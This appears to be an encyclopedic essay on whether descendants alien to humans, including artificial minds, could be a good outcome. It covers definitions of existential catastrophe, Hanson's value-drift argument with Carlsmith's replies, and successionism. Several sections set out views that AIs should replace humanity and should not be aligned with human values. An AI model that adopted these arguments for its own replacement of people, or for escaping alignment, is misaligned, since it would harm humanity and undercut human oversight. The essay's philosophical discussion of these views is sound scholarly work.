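# Whether descendants who are alien to us can be a good outcome

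## What it means for descendants to be alien to us

Philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have long asked what sort of beings will come after us, and whether it would be good or bad if they were very unlike us. Some writers think a world run by minds we could barely recognise might be as good as any human world, or better, while others think it would have lost most of what makes a future worth hoping for. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "alien", "humanity" and "extinction" each have more than one meaning.

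### Kinds of descendant

In this debate, a descendant is any mind that comes from humanity by birth, modification, copying or design, whatever it is made of. A successor is a descendant that has replaced humanity as the main shaper of the future. Many descendants might never become successors, because altered people or thinking machines could live alongside ordinary humans for a very long time without taking over that role.

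Biologically altered people are the most like us. Their genes, organs or lifespans differ from ours through deliberate changes or further evolution, but they still grow up in bodies. Uploaded minds, also called whole-brain emulations, would be software copies of particular human brains, so each would begin with a person's memories and feelings about other people. Artificial minds inherit only what comes from their makers or the material they learn from, rather than from a particular person's brain, and that can be hard to foresee. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, titled a September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind". According to Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), Pachocki wrote there that AI is more grown than designed, and that large-scale training surprises even the people who do it.

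We can't tell how alien a descendant would be just from what kind of descendant it is. An upload would start out as close to us as a copied mind can be. But digital minds might be easy to duplicate and modify, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and under competition they could then evolve quickly. The thousandth version of an upload might have less in common with us than a well-made artificial mind does when it is first created.

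### Alien in experience and alien in values

A descendant is alien in experience if it has conscious states, or a way of life, that present humans cannot imagine from the inside. It is alien in values if it wants things that present humans would not want even with full information and careful reflection. Some of what our descendants want may shock us at first but win us over once we understand the reasons, and those values would not count as alien. Nobody knows quite where our own reflection would lead, or whether different people would reach the same conclusions, so it will often be unclear whether a descendant's values are alien or ones we would come to share.

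The two kinds of strangeness can come separately, as four invented descendants show.

Ines lives in the year 2400. Her edited genes protect her from cancer and will let her live to two hundred. She works, quarrels with her sister and wants her children to grow up honest. Neither her experience nor her values are alien to us.

Forty is a hypothetical uploaded mind that splits into forty copies every morning, sends them off to do different things, and merges their memories at night. We cannot imagine what it is like to remember the same day in forty different ways. But Forty is alien to us only in its experience, since it cares about friendship, truth and the relief of suffering for reasons we would recognise.

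The lake-diggers are alien to us only in their values. They are altered people on a distant planet who feel hunger, grief and warm sunlight just as we do. Above all, they want every lake to be perfectly circular, and they would let a child drown rather than spoil a shoreline. They have no hidden reason for this that would persuade us.

The moon-keeper, an artificial mind spread through a cloud of machines around a star, is alien in both its experience and its values. Its conscious states include nothing like sight, pleasure or the sense of being a particular individual. It wants a set of lifeless moons to have a certain pattern of temperatures, as an end in itself.

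Most of the unease about strange descendants is about creatures like the moon-keeper, but Forty and the lake-diggers are better for testing what causes it. Someone who would gladly leave the world to Forty but not to the lake-diggers cares more about shared values than about familiar experience. A machine with no conscious states is a different case because it has no experience that could be alien to us. Many writers think that a universe containing only such machines would have no value.

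### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gives the standard definition: an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as *Homo sapiens*, because Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If people evolved, or modified themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, our species would no longer exist by the biological definition. Bostrom holds that this need not be a catastrophe in any sense and might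 be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. He adds that permanently preventing such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

The wide definition greatly increases Bostrom's estimate of how much life the future could hold. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ biological human life-years. For emulated human brains running on computer hardware, the figure is at least 10⁵⁴, a hundred billion billion times as many. If those figures are even roughly right, nearly all the life that could come from Earth is digital, and a definition restricted to *Homo sapiens* would exclude it.

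In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reaches a similar view by revising the definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. She notes that at most premature extinction could count, because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. She also replaces "the human species" with "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". From an impartial view, which gives no extra weight to our own kind, she thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and their high degree of sentience, meaning their capacity for well-being. Enhanced people or artificial minds could have both. Even this definition is too narrow for her purposes, since a permanent world dictatorship that kept most future people wretched might be about as bad without any extinction. Her later definitions are based on the loss of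 value, or of expected value, however it happens.

Greaves says in a footnote that if machines without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the machines went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. The minds in charge could therefore be different from those whose welfare makes the future good. She also acknowledges that much of this assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad. That follows easily if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but it is much less clear if an outcome can be bad only by being bad for somebody.

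Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of this way of thinking, has named what Bostrom's definition leaves out. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) defines terminal extinction as our species dying out forever, whether or not anything follows it, and final extinction as our species dying out forever and leaving no successors. Torres adds normative extinction, in which we do have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. One of Torres's examples is an artificial mind that kills everyone to turn the world into paperclips. This would be terminal but not final extinction, because the machine itself is a successor.

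| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered people thrive, and the last *Homo sapiens* dies of old age | Yes | No | No, if their future is good enough |
| Unconscious machines displace us and make paperclips | Yes | No | Yes, if value needs consciousness |
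| A cruel world government lasts for ever | No | No | Yes |

The answers in the first two columns are the same for altered people and paperclip machines. The two cases differ in what the successors are like, and Bostrom's definition does not specify which qualities successors need. He says only that intelligence may be necessary and is not sufficient.

People who agree in public may therefore want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that the statement "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker says which extinction, and whether they object to the dying or to the absence afterwards. Someone who says it may want to keep our species, be indifferent to it, or even want something better in its place. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds similar ambiguity among philosophers who write on extinction, who use "humanity"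 in many senses with no clear agreement on what it means.

### Growth or loss

Optimists see our descendants' divergence from us as growth. We know only the goods our brains can grasp, and other brains might grasp others. A two-year-old can't understand a scientist's delight in a proof, but that doesn't make the delight less valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, warns that keeping humanity as it is forever "may also squander our legacy", and expects that to reach our full potential we would have to become something beyond today's humanity. On this view, it would be disappointing if we could easily understand the people of the far future.

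The pessimistic reading has two versions. In one, descendants lose something precious, such as love, curiosity or consciousness, and do not miss it. In the other, forces that nobody chose determine what descendants become. Assadi calls the second possibility an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have picked. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everybody farmed, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced.

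Something similar could happen to digital minds. Assadi suggests that if they compete for work, the versions that focus harder will spread, and these may enjoy their work more or may simply be more afraid of doing it badly. Features that don't help them compete may disappear, as the feet of whales' ancestors did. In an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, consciousness is one of those features. In another of his scenarios, which goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, settlers spread through space until those who want resources only to make more settlers have crowded out everyone who wanted them for anything else.

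Assadi thinks that an evolutionary future could be prevented by a world government, by strong agreements among many powers, or by weapons technology that favours defence so heavily that a community can ignore its rivals. If nothing else could prevent it, its chance is at least the chance that none of these safeguards appears. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of appearing if the others don't should therefore put the chance of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more. Nobody knows the real odds, but only someone quite confident in at least one safeguard could call that chance negligible. Assadi adds that an unchosen future need not be bad, and leaves open how good or bad it would be. Farming suggests why it need not be bad, since foragers would probably have refused it but few people now would undo it.

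### From Wells to Minsky

Both readings appear early in fiction. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller goes some eight hundred thousand years into the future and finds that humanity has split into two species. The Eloi are small, pretty and idle, and live in the sun. The Morlocks are pale, live underground among machines, and eat the Eloi. The traveller guesses that as the industrial system of Wells's day continued, the gulf between owners and workers kept widening, without anyone intending it, until they became separate species. He shudders at his first clear sight of a Morlock, which looks to him like a human spider, well before he learns what Morlocks eat. He then has to admit that it too is descended from humans.

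In Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, a new human species arises by deliberate design rather than blind splitting. The narrator is one of the Last Men, who live on Neptune some two billion years from now, and EBSCO's *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* counts eighteen human species in the story. The Fifth Men are an artificial species, and their makers work out the plan in great detail before they try to produce a single individual. The passage that matters most for the later debate is in *Last and First Men (4)* (2026), an instalment reprinted by the website HILOBROW. In it, the narrator says that the ideals of the Fifth Men are as far beyond our grasp as ours are beyond the grasp of apes. The Fifth Men still have the old human aims and achieve them better than anyone before, but they increasingly put new aims first.

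Optimists still compare our view of our descendants to an ape's view of us, but they sometimes conclude too much from it. The comparison shows that a life can be good even if a simpler mind cannot see why. But an ape understands neither string quartets nor factory farms, so our inability to understand our descendants' ideals is no evidence that those ideals are good.

Half a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec turned the idea into a forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argues that humans depend on both their genes and the culture they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec describes a world in which humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and expects it to differ from the living world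 as much as the living world differs from lifeless chemistry. He was cheerful about this prospect because he saw the machines as our children, and parents do not usually consider it a disaster when their children outlive them.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) uses the same word when he answers the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children". He imagines a more gradual change than Moravec does, in which we replace worn-out organs, then attach new parts to the brain, then replace the brain piece by piece until we have become machines. Minsky therefore sees little sense in talk of "us" and "them". He expects that such minds could think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem as long to them as a year does to us. That would make their experience very alien to us, even if every one of them had started life as a human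 child. Minsky also asks who should decide what new minds are like. The comparison with children tends to hide this question, because ordinary parents do not choose most of what their children are like, while the makers of new minds might choose nearly all of it.

### Transhumanists and successionists

Transhumanists have since taken up Minsky's gradual route, and successionists have taken up Moravec's takeover. Transhumanists want technology to transform human beings, ideally including themselves, into something with far greater powers. Successionists hold that artificial minds should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2026) writes that successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values, and they accept that humanity may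 go extinct as a result. Samuel met staff from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a successionist gathering.

Richard Sutton, a machine learning researcher, is the most eminent of those who argue this openly. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, records that many readers took him to be endorsing replacement. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*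 (2025) proposes that the view appeals to people who build a technology they fear because believing that our replacement would be good relieves the psychological strain. That may well be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that transhumanists and successionists do disagree, but less than the new label suggests. Transhumanists want future beings to be extensions of us, and want an AI with human-friendly aims to help achieve this. Successionists are content with machines that have no such link to us. Many transhumanists object strongly to that, but on Torres's account most people in both groups expect or accept a world without *Homo sapiens*, which anyone who worries only about successionists will miss.

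Torres recognises that some people want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to live on beside them, and calls this the coexistence view, in contrast to the replacement view. But Torres thinks coexistence is wildly implausible, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans, who would take up resources that posthumans could use for other things.

Torres is right that neither programme contains a promise to keep our species going. The argument against coexistence is weaker, because a prediction about how posthumans would behave cannot show that transhumanists want us gone. It also assumes that posthumans would see uselessness as a reason to get rid of someone. The lake-diggers might get rid of us if we were camped on a shoreline. Forty, who cares about friendship and suffering, presumably would not, unless the kind of competition Assadi describes forced it to. Whether coexistence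 could last therefore depends on what posthumans value and how hard they have to compete.

### Where the argument turns

The dispute is mostly about the world that results from such a change, but some work, including *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), addresses how the change happens.

Anyone who thinks it is enough that our successors live well should be content to leave the universe to the lake-diggers, provided their lives go well on the whole, and also to the moon-keeper, if its strange states are good ones. It is not obvious how we could find out whether the moon-keeper's states are good.

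Some may object that welfare is not enough, and that successors must also share our values, or the values we would reach on reflection. People who hold this view can welcome Forty and reject the lake-diggers, however happy the lake-diggers are. But nobody's values exactly match anyone else's, so much depends on how close the match has to be, and on whether a small mismatch removes a little of the outcome's value or nearly all of it.

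Someone might also think that humanity itself should continue, whatever else the future contains. On this view, Forty would not be enough. Even if its life were splendid and its values the best of ours, something would still have gone wrong if no human beings were left.

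## How far our descendants would drift from us, and what our ancestors' case shows

Ines, the gene-edited woman of 2400 in the example above, has values much like ours. The economist Robin Hanson sees little reason to expect descendants like her. If he is right, even descendants with human parents may not share our values, and people who fear alien successors should worry about biological descendants as well as machines.

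### Hanson's three premises

In 2023 Hanson argued that our descendants will probably come to hold values very different from ours even if nobody ever builds an artificial mind. He starts from the premise that human culture is plastic, since anthropologists have found societies that differ enormously in what they admire and forbid, although everyone starts life with much the same sort of brain. He claims that cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and forecasts that these rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours. Hanson calls them "unaligned", a word AI researchers use for a machine that is not trying to do what its makers want. The process is usually called value drift, meaning change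 in values over generations that does not come from better reasoning.

The forecast rests on the history of economic growth. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson gives rough doubling times for the economy. Twenty thousand years ago it took about 250,000 years to double, a few centuries ago about a thousand, and now about fifteen. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold the first time and about 67-fold the second, so another jump of fifty-fold or more would be in line with the past. It would cut the doubling time to under four months. But two earlier jumps are a thin basis for predicting a third. Someone who doubts the forecast can still accept the rest of the argument and expect the same divergence to take many centuries.

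Hanson asks us to imagine a world that changes as much in ten years as ours would in a thousand at the present rate. That is a hundredfold speed-up, twice the minimum in his forecast. Even the fiftyfold minimum would fit five centuries of change into ten years. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, as it does now, it doubles about 67 times in a thousand years. It doubled only ten or so times between the first farms and the steam engine, at a rate of once per thousand years, and cannot have doubled more than about twenty times in the three centuries since. If values keep pace with the economy, Hanson's decade would change them more than twice as much as the whole period since farming began.

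Values can change a lot and still end up near where they started, because later changes can reverse earlier ones. Hanson himself thinks that rich societies are partly returning to the values of foragers, with their looser sexual rules and dislike of hierarchy, after thousands of years of stricter farming values. Suppose each doubling moved values one step in a random direction. After 67 doublings, they would typically be only about eight steps from where they began, because the typical distance from the start of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. They would end up much further away if something kept pushing them in the same direction.

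Hanson's timing also means that we might meet these descendants, who would be more powerful than us. He hopes that older minds could retire quietly to the margins and live off their investments, but he admits that such rapid change makes this far from assured. He sounds more relaxed in conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. He says that change will not outpace our ability to adapt, and that we could still cope if the economy doubled every year. That would be a fifteenfold speed-up, less than a third of what he forecasts. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means whoever dominates the economy at the time, which would be little comfort to anyone no longer in that group.

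### What forty years of surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about family, religion and morality since 1981. Hanson's *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of the 40 questions that appeared in every round, covering 406,185 respondents in 76 countries that had taken part more than once. The analysts calculated each country's average answer to each question and measured how widely those averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions between 1981 and 2022, though it should have shrunk if trade, travel and television were making everyone alike.

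Countries moved apart most on individual freedom. The spread between them rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 per cent on prostitution and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. When their countries were first surveyed, for example, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest round, the Australian figure had fallen to 18 per cent and the Pakistani figure had risen to 49 per cent.

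These results support Hanson's claim that culture is plastic. Within one lifetime, far too short for genes to play much part, two countries that had roughly agreed about children came to disagree widely. The results give less support to the claim that values change at the pace of the economy, because two places can grow equally fast while their values change at different speeds and even in opposite directions. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from zero to one, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Over about the same period, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong but fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

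The survey cannot settle Hanson's premise about the very long run, because it covers only four decades, with nothing close to a fiftyfold acceleration in them. The analysis also measures how far countries are from one another, not how far each is from its own past. If every country had changed in the same way at the same speed, the analysts would have found no divergence. The divergence has not been steady, either. In a fixed group of 33 countries, national values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the analysts found no clear further change in the 2010s.

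In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests to Hanson that such changes are only on the surface. She thinks that people's practical aims change a great deal while their deeper values, such as enjoying one's experiences, stay much the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He adds that we are poor judges of which of our aims are basic, since people often cannot tell whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

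Hanson also asks how general a value has to be before we mind losing it. Most of us could bear losing a favourite song if people still loved hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still loved music. Perhaps we could even bear losing music if people loved something else as difficult and expressive. He sees no principled place to stop, which makes it hard to say exactly how much change is too much. But we don't need an exact limit to see that the lake-diggers, who would let a child drown to keep a shoreline circular, have lost something we care about at every level of generality.

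Mowshowitz thinks that human values have stayed within bounds so far. If someone offered him a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, he would not be overjoyed, but he would mostly be fine with it, and he thinks the same of most past societies. He attributes this to how biological humans work. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's paper on whether humanity will choose its future, agrees that our biology at least strongly biases us towards certain values. He also doubts that value drift has been the main cause of social change. In the shift to farming, technology and the economy changed, and values followed to a significant degree. People did not take up farming because they had become keener on slavery or less afraid of disease. He guesses that the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic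 change.

### Whether machines would differ more than our children

If biology is what holds human values in place, artificial minds might drift much further than our children, though Hanson is not convinced. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) argues that we cannot tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. For example, evolution gave us a taste for sugar, and we went on to invent sucralose. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that this argument proves too much, because selection or training of some kind shapes all descendants. He says that however we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them", we cannot predict what "they" will want, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to kill us and should stop them from ever existing.

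Some people reply to Hanson that AI will change faster than human descendants would. He answers that human culture could change quickly too, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures themselves live through. Others reply that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson thinks the difference is much smaller than they claim, because culture makes humans quite pliable.

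Garfinkel's point about biology is a better answer than Hanson allows. A human baby is born with hunger, fear and a need for affection, which limit how much any culture can shape it. An AI need not start with any of these traits. But biology limits drift only in descendants who keep it. Gene editing could weaken these traits, and an upload might be able to switch some of them off within hours.

Hanson thinks that people who fear AIs so much more than they fear future humans are "othering" AIs, or treating difference itself as a threat. He returned to the subject in a September 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs". The fullest reply is Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, people think AIs are likelier than future humans to kill us, steal from us or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks they are wrong on every count, so he attributes their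 extra fear to prejudice in favour of their own group.

Carlsmith answers that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, it is reasonable to want to protect your children from him. Hanson expects AIs to be less like Bob than people suppose, because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans now do, and the law will restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued this well enough. A machine can fit into the economy without sharing our values, and laws that protect us may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. He is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans would be stranger than we think.

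### Competition that nobody steers

Selection could keep pushing values in the same direction for a very long time. Bostrom's paper "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes how this might eliminate everything we care about while minds went on becoming more capable. In one scenario, uploaded minds can rent mental skills from specialised modules instead of maintaining their own. An upload might start by renting arithmetic and later do the same with other abilities. Uploads who rent more work more cheaply, so they can afford more copies of themselves than uploads who insist on doing their own thinking. Eventually there may be only modules trading with other modules, and no whole mind left for whom anything is good or bad.

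In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop having fun. He suggests that we enjoy jokes, dancing and art partly because displaying such talents helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. A future mind might prove its abilities more easily, perhaps with a certificate from a trusted inspector, and time spent dancing would then be wasted. The fittest way of life might be endless repetitive work.

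Forty, the upload whose copies merge their memories every night, could disappear like this. Suppose a rival version skips the merging, and the time saved lets its numbers grow four per cent a year faster. If the two begin equally common, the rivals will outnumber Forty's kind by about fifty to one after a century, even if nobody ever decides that merging memories is pointless.

Our descendants might still have feelings. Selection would remove consciousness only if minds without it could do the same work using fewer resources, and nobody knows whether they could. If a mind has to feel something in order to plan and negotiate, competition would preserve feeling, although it might preserve fear as readily as joy.

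Assadi describes two ways competition can determine the future. It can keep a practice in place because anyone who gives it up loses, or it can change what the competitors want. The second would be harder to undo, because even if everyone later agreed to stop competing and choose a future together, they would choose it with the values that competition had left them.

He also explains why modern life may hide the danger. Most people now live far above subsistence, so they can keep habits that do not help them compete. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then bring people back to bare survival. Rapid invention protects us too, because the most successful way of life keeps changing before selection can spread it everywhere. On Hanson's account, values change fastest while technology does, but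 on Assadi's, selection may be most thorough after technology has stopped advancing, so slower change would not necessarily make the future safer.

People can also direct selection. In a passage quoted in the discussion under Hanson's post, Maarten Boudry compares AI systems to dogs. Dogs evolve, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and most breeders want friendly ones. Companies likewise choose which AI systems to develop and release, and they try to eliminate behaviour that customers dislike. The comparison is reassuring only as long as people keep that control and select for actual friendliness rather than the appearance of it.

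Technology might stop values from changing. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age or die, could store complicated values without copying errors, and could be reset to an earlier state if their goals shifted. Whoever first set those goals could choose the future for everyone. A world government, one of the safeguards he considers, could become tyrannical and last a very long time, with no free country left to compare it with. Assadi therefore urges caution even about trying to prevent an outcome he takes seriously. He says that fitness and moral worth are different properties and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. But the present world is largely a product of evolution, and it contains many good things.

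### The argument from our ancestors

Hanson replies to people alarmed by such futures that our own existence once depended on somebody taking the same risk. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he lists things about us that the ancients would have disliked. We have abandoned their gods and stopped honouring our family lines. We talk back to our elders, indulge ourselves, sleep around and put romance before duty to our families. Our power over nature would also have disturbed many of them. Few of us wish they had been able to stop these changes. Hanson thinks that, by the same reasoning, our dislike of what our descendants may become is a poor reason to stop them.

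He also thinks it is unfair for one generation to decide what later ones may be. Parents raise children to resemble them but let them choose some things for themselves. He doubts that the result would have been good if the people of 1960 had decided what every future computer could be like, or had spent twenty years thinking about it before building any more. The argument from ancestors is mainly about whether later generations' values would be good, which is a separate question from whether they have a right to shape themselves.

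Hanson's list mixes up several kinds of change. Mowshowitz expects that an ancient Egyptian would get over the shock and be delighted by our long lives, good houses and freedom from disease. He also expects that most people of the past would, on reflection, come to accept most of our attitudes. Some of the old values were also means to an end. People worshipped Apollo partly to get things from him, so a worshipper who found that this did not work might give him up without much regret. Hanson replies that attitudes to marriage, family, war and death did not seem like means to an end to the people who held them.

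### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that there is something uncomfortable about trying to control what later people value. But he thinks the fact that we are glad the Greeks did not control our values proves almost nothing. Nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and so is glad that nobody steered them towards different ones. Suppose we accidentally created a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They too would be glad that we had left their values alone, because otherwise there would have been less suffering.

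Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. Inhabitants of a good future would almost certainly approve of the process that produced their values, but so would inhabitants of a terrible one, so their approval is almost no evidence about which future they are in. Likewise, our approval of the process that produced our values is almost no evidence about whether the Greeks' future, which we live in, is a good one.

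Carlsmith instead asks whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made us more Greek. A traditional answer is that they would, which he illustrates with Aristotle, who defended slavery. If we could explain to Aristotle why nobody is by nature another person's property, perhaps he would come to agree. In that case, if he had somehow prevented abolition for ever, he would have made a mistake by his own standards, because leaving the future alone would have served his deeper values better than protecting the opinions he held.

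This would be a good argument for us to leave the future alone as well, but Hanson cannot easily use it, because it depends on reason leading later people to conclusions that earlier people would have reached too. He tells Mowshowitz that arguments seldom change values, and that people mostly go along with their world as it changes. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, repeats that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason".

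Carlsmith takes Hanson to mean that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection. If we follow the Greeks' example and leave our descendants' values alone, we should expect to be horrified by our descendants even after full reflection. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. Some philosophers think that careful reflection would reveal the moral truth to us. On their view, a future that horrified us after such reflection really would be horrifying.

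Hanson can deny that reason drives history and still hold that our ancestors would accept much of what happened, because people might endorse a change in values on reflection even if reasoning didn't cause it. Suppose a society gives up arranged marriage because young people move to the cities for work, and no argument ever persuades anybody. Their great-grandparents might still approve if they understood how the new marriages turned out. But Hanson would then need to explain why unreasoned change led to values our ancestors would endorse, and give a reason to expect it to do so again at fifty times the speed. Otherwise, it may just be luck that we ended up with values the Greeks would endorse.

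The Aristotle example is uncertain because we cannot test whether better arguments, or life in a rich society that did not rely on slaves, would have changed his mind about slavery. His own *Politics* mentions people who thought slavery contrary to nature, so he had met the objection and rejected it. Since we are sure that slavery is wrong, we are inclined to imagine him agreeing with us. The essayist Gwern warns that moral progress as a whole could be an illusion, since random changes can look like a pattern, especially to someone who leaves a few of them out. Carlsmith says only that "one traditional answer" is that Aristotle would have changed his mind, and that Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be.

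In October 2026 Hanson opened his post "Mistaking Context for Virtue" with a similar thought experiment. He imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options, and teaching them new facts. If they would soon think much as we do, many of our differences from them are shallow and come from circumstances. Carlsmith could welcome that result, because it would suggest they might have accepted our world. But it would also mean that we could lose the values we are proud of if our circumstances changed back, such as if growth stopped and people returned to subsistence.

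Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, the most extreme form of Hanson's prediction, that human values left to themselves would drift until the future was worthless by our standards. In that case, people who care about the future have a reason to influence it, with or without AI. They can leave room for changes that we would endorse on reflection, rather than freezing today's opinions. Their influence need not involve brainwashing either. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Diverting it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, does nothing to Sally's mind, because she doesn't exist. He adds that brainwashing is a more serious worry with present-day AI, because training it does not create a mind from scratch. He is still uneasy about deciding what future people will care about.

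### What Hanson can still say

Hanson can deny that the future would be worthless by our standards. He calls the paperclip-maker a cartoon because he cannot imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour it. Many of our values exist because they are useful, and he expects these to last as long as they stay useful. He also expects AIs to inherit our quarrels and to still argue with real feeling about Plato and Aristotle long after we are gone.

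If Hanson is right, the future may not be horrifying on reflection, and Carlsmith's objection is much weaker. But he is predicting that our descendants will resemble us, which fits badly with the rest of his case. He also wants Grace to agree that human values could change to any degree, given time, and someone who believes that should not be confident that Plato will survive. Carlsmith also doubts whether what does get passed on will include the things we care about.

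Hanson's other defence is that controlling values would mean giving up too much. A civilisation that insisted on keeping its descendants familiar would have to stop them from leaving for other stars, since nobody could supervise them there. He thinks it would then slowly decay in the solar system. He would rather it spread across perhaps a million galaxies, with descendants who are very weird by our standards. A comment on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* suggests a third option, which is to spend some time trying to understand value drift before allowing much of it. The commenter admits that such a pause might never end, but thinks the question is worth more than ten years out of a billion. Hanson doubts that the delay would make much difference in the long run, because people learn most things by doing them.

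Hanson has become much less cheerful about value change since 2024. He gave a talk that year on what he calls cultural drift, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out the steps of his argument. Competition between species does more to produce well-adapted creatures than competition within a species, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. The number of separate cultures has fallen sharply over the last few centuries, so most change now happens inside a few large ones. War and famine have also become rarer, so cultures with harmful habits no longer die out as they once did. Norms keep changing quickly, but little now removes the harmful changes.

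He saw the survey results above as mildly good news, because most of the world had not followed the rich West. But in *World Value Drift* he still thinks there is far too little variety for such weak selection to work on, and he suspects that the world's elites are closer to the Western trend and that everyone else will eventually follow them. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels betrayed by it, so at least one person living in the Greeks' future is not entirely glad of how it turned out.

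Bostrom worries that strong selection will eliminate whatever does not help minds compete, while Hanson worries that selection has become too weak to keep a culture alive. Both could be right if a few centuries of drift are followed by a long age of harsh competition. In an interview on the podcast The Trajectory, Hanson warned that the present world order is likely to collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one.

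This later work makes Hanson's position more consistent, because he no longer has to treat every change in values as harmless. He can object to changes that would lead a culture to collapse and accept those that help it last. But a culture can last for reasons unrelated to whether it is good. The lake-diggers might run a stable and prosperous society for a million years, and Carlsmith could still ask Hanson the same question about them.

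## The argument that better-off successors should take our place

Perhaps a future is good simply when those who live in it have good lives. If so, it would not matter whether our descendants kept our values, or whether any of them were human, and a future without us might be better than one with us. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can make artificial minds whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that they can use the resources we now live on.

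### What Shiller assumes

Shiller assumes we will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait we want, including consciousness, emotion, close relationships, creativity and free will in whatever sense we have it. He expects most doubts to be about consciousness, but argues only briefly, in a footnote, that artificial minds could have it. His argument is that artificial parts are getting better at doing what neurons do, so with enough of them in the right arrangement we could build creatures that act just as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to think that they feel as we do.

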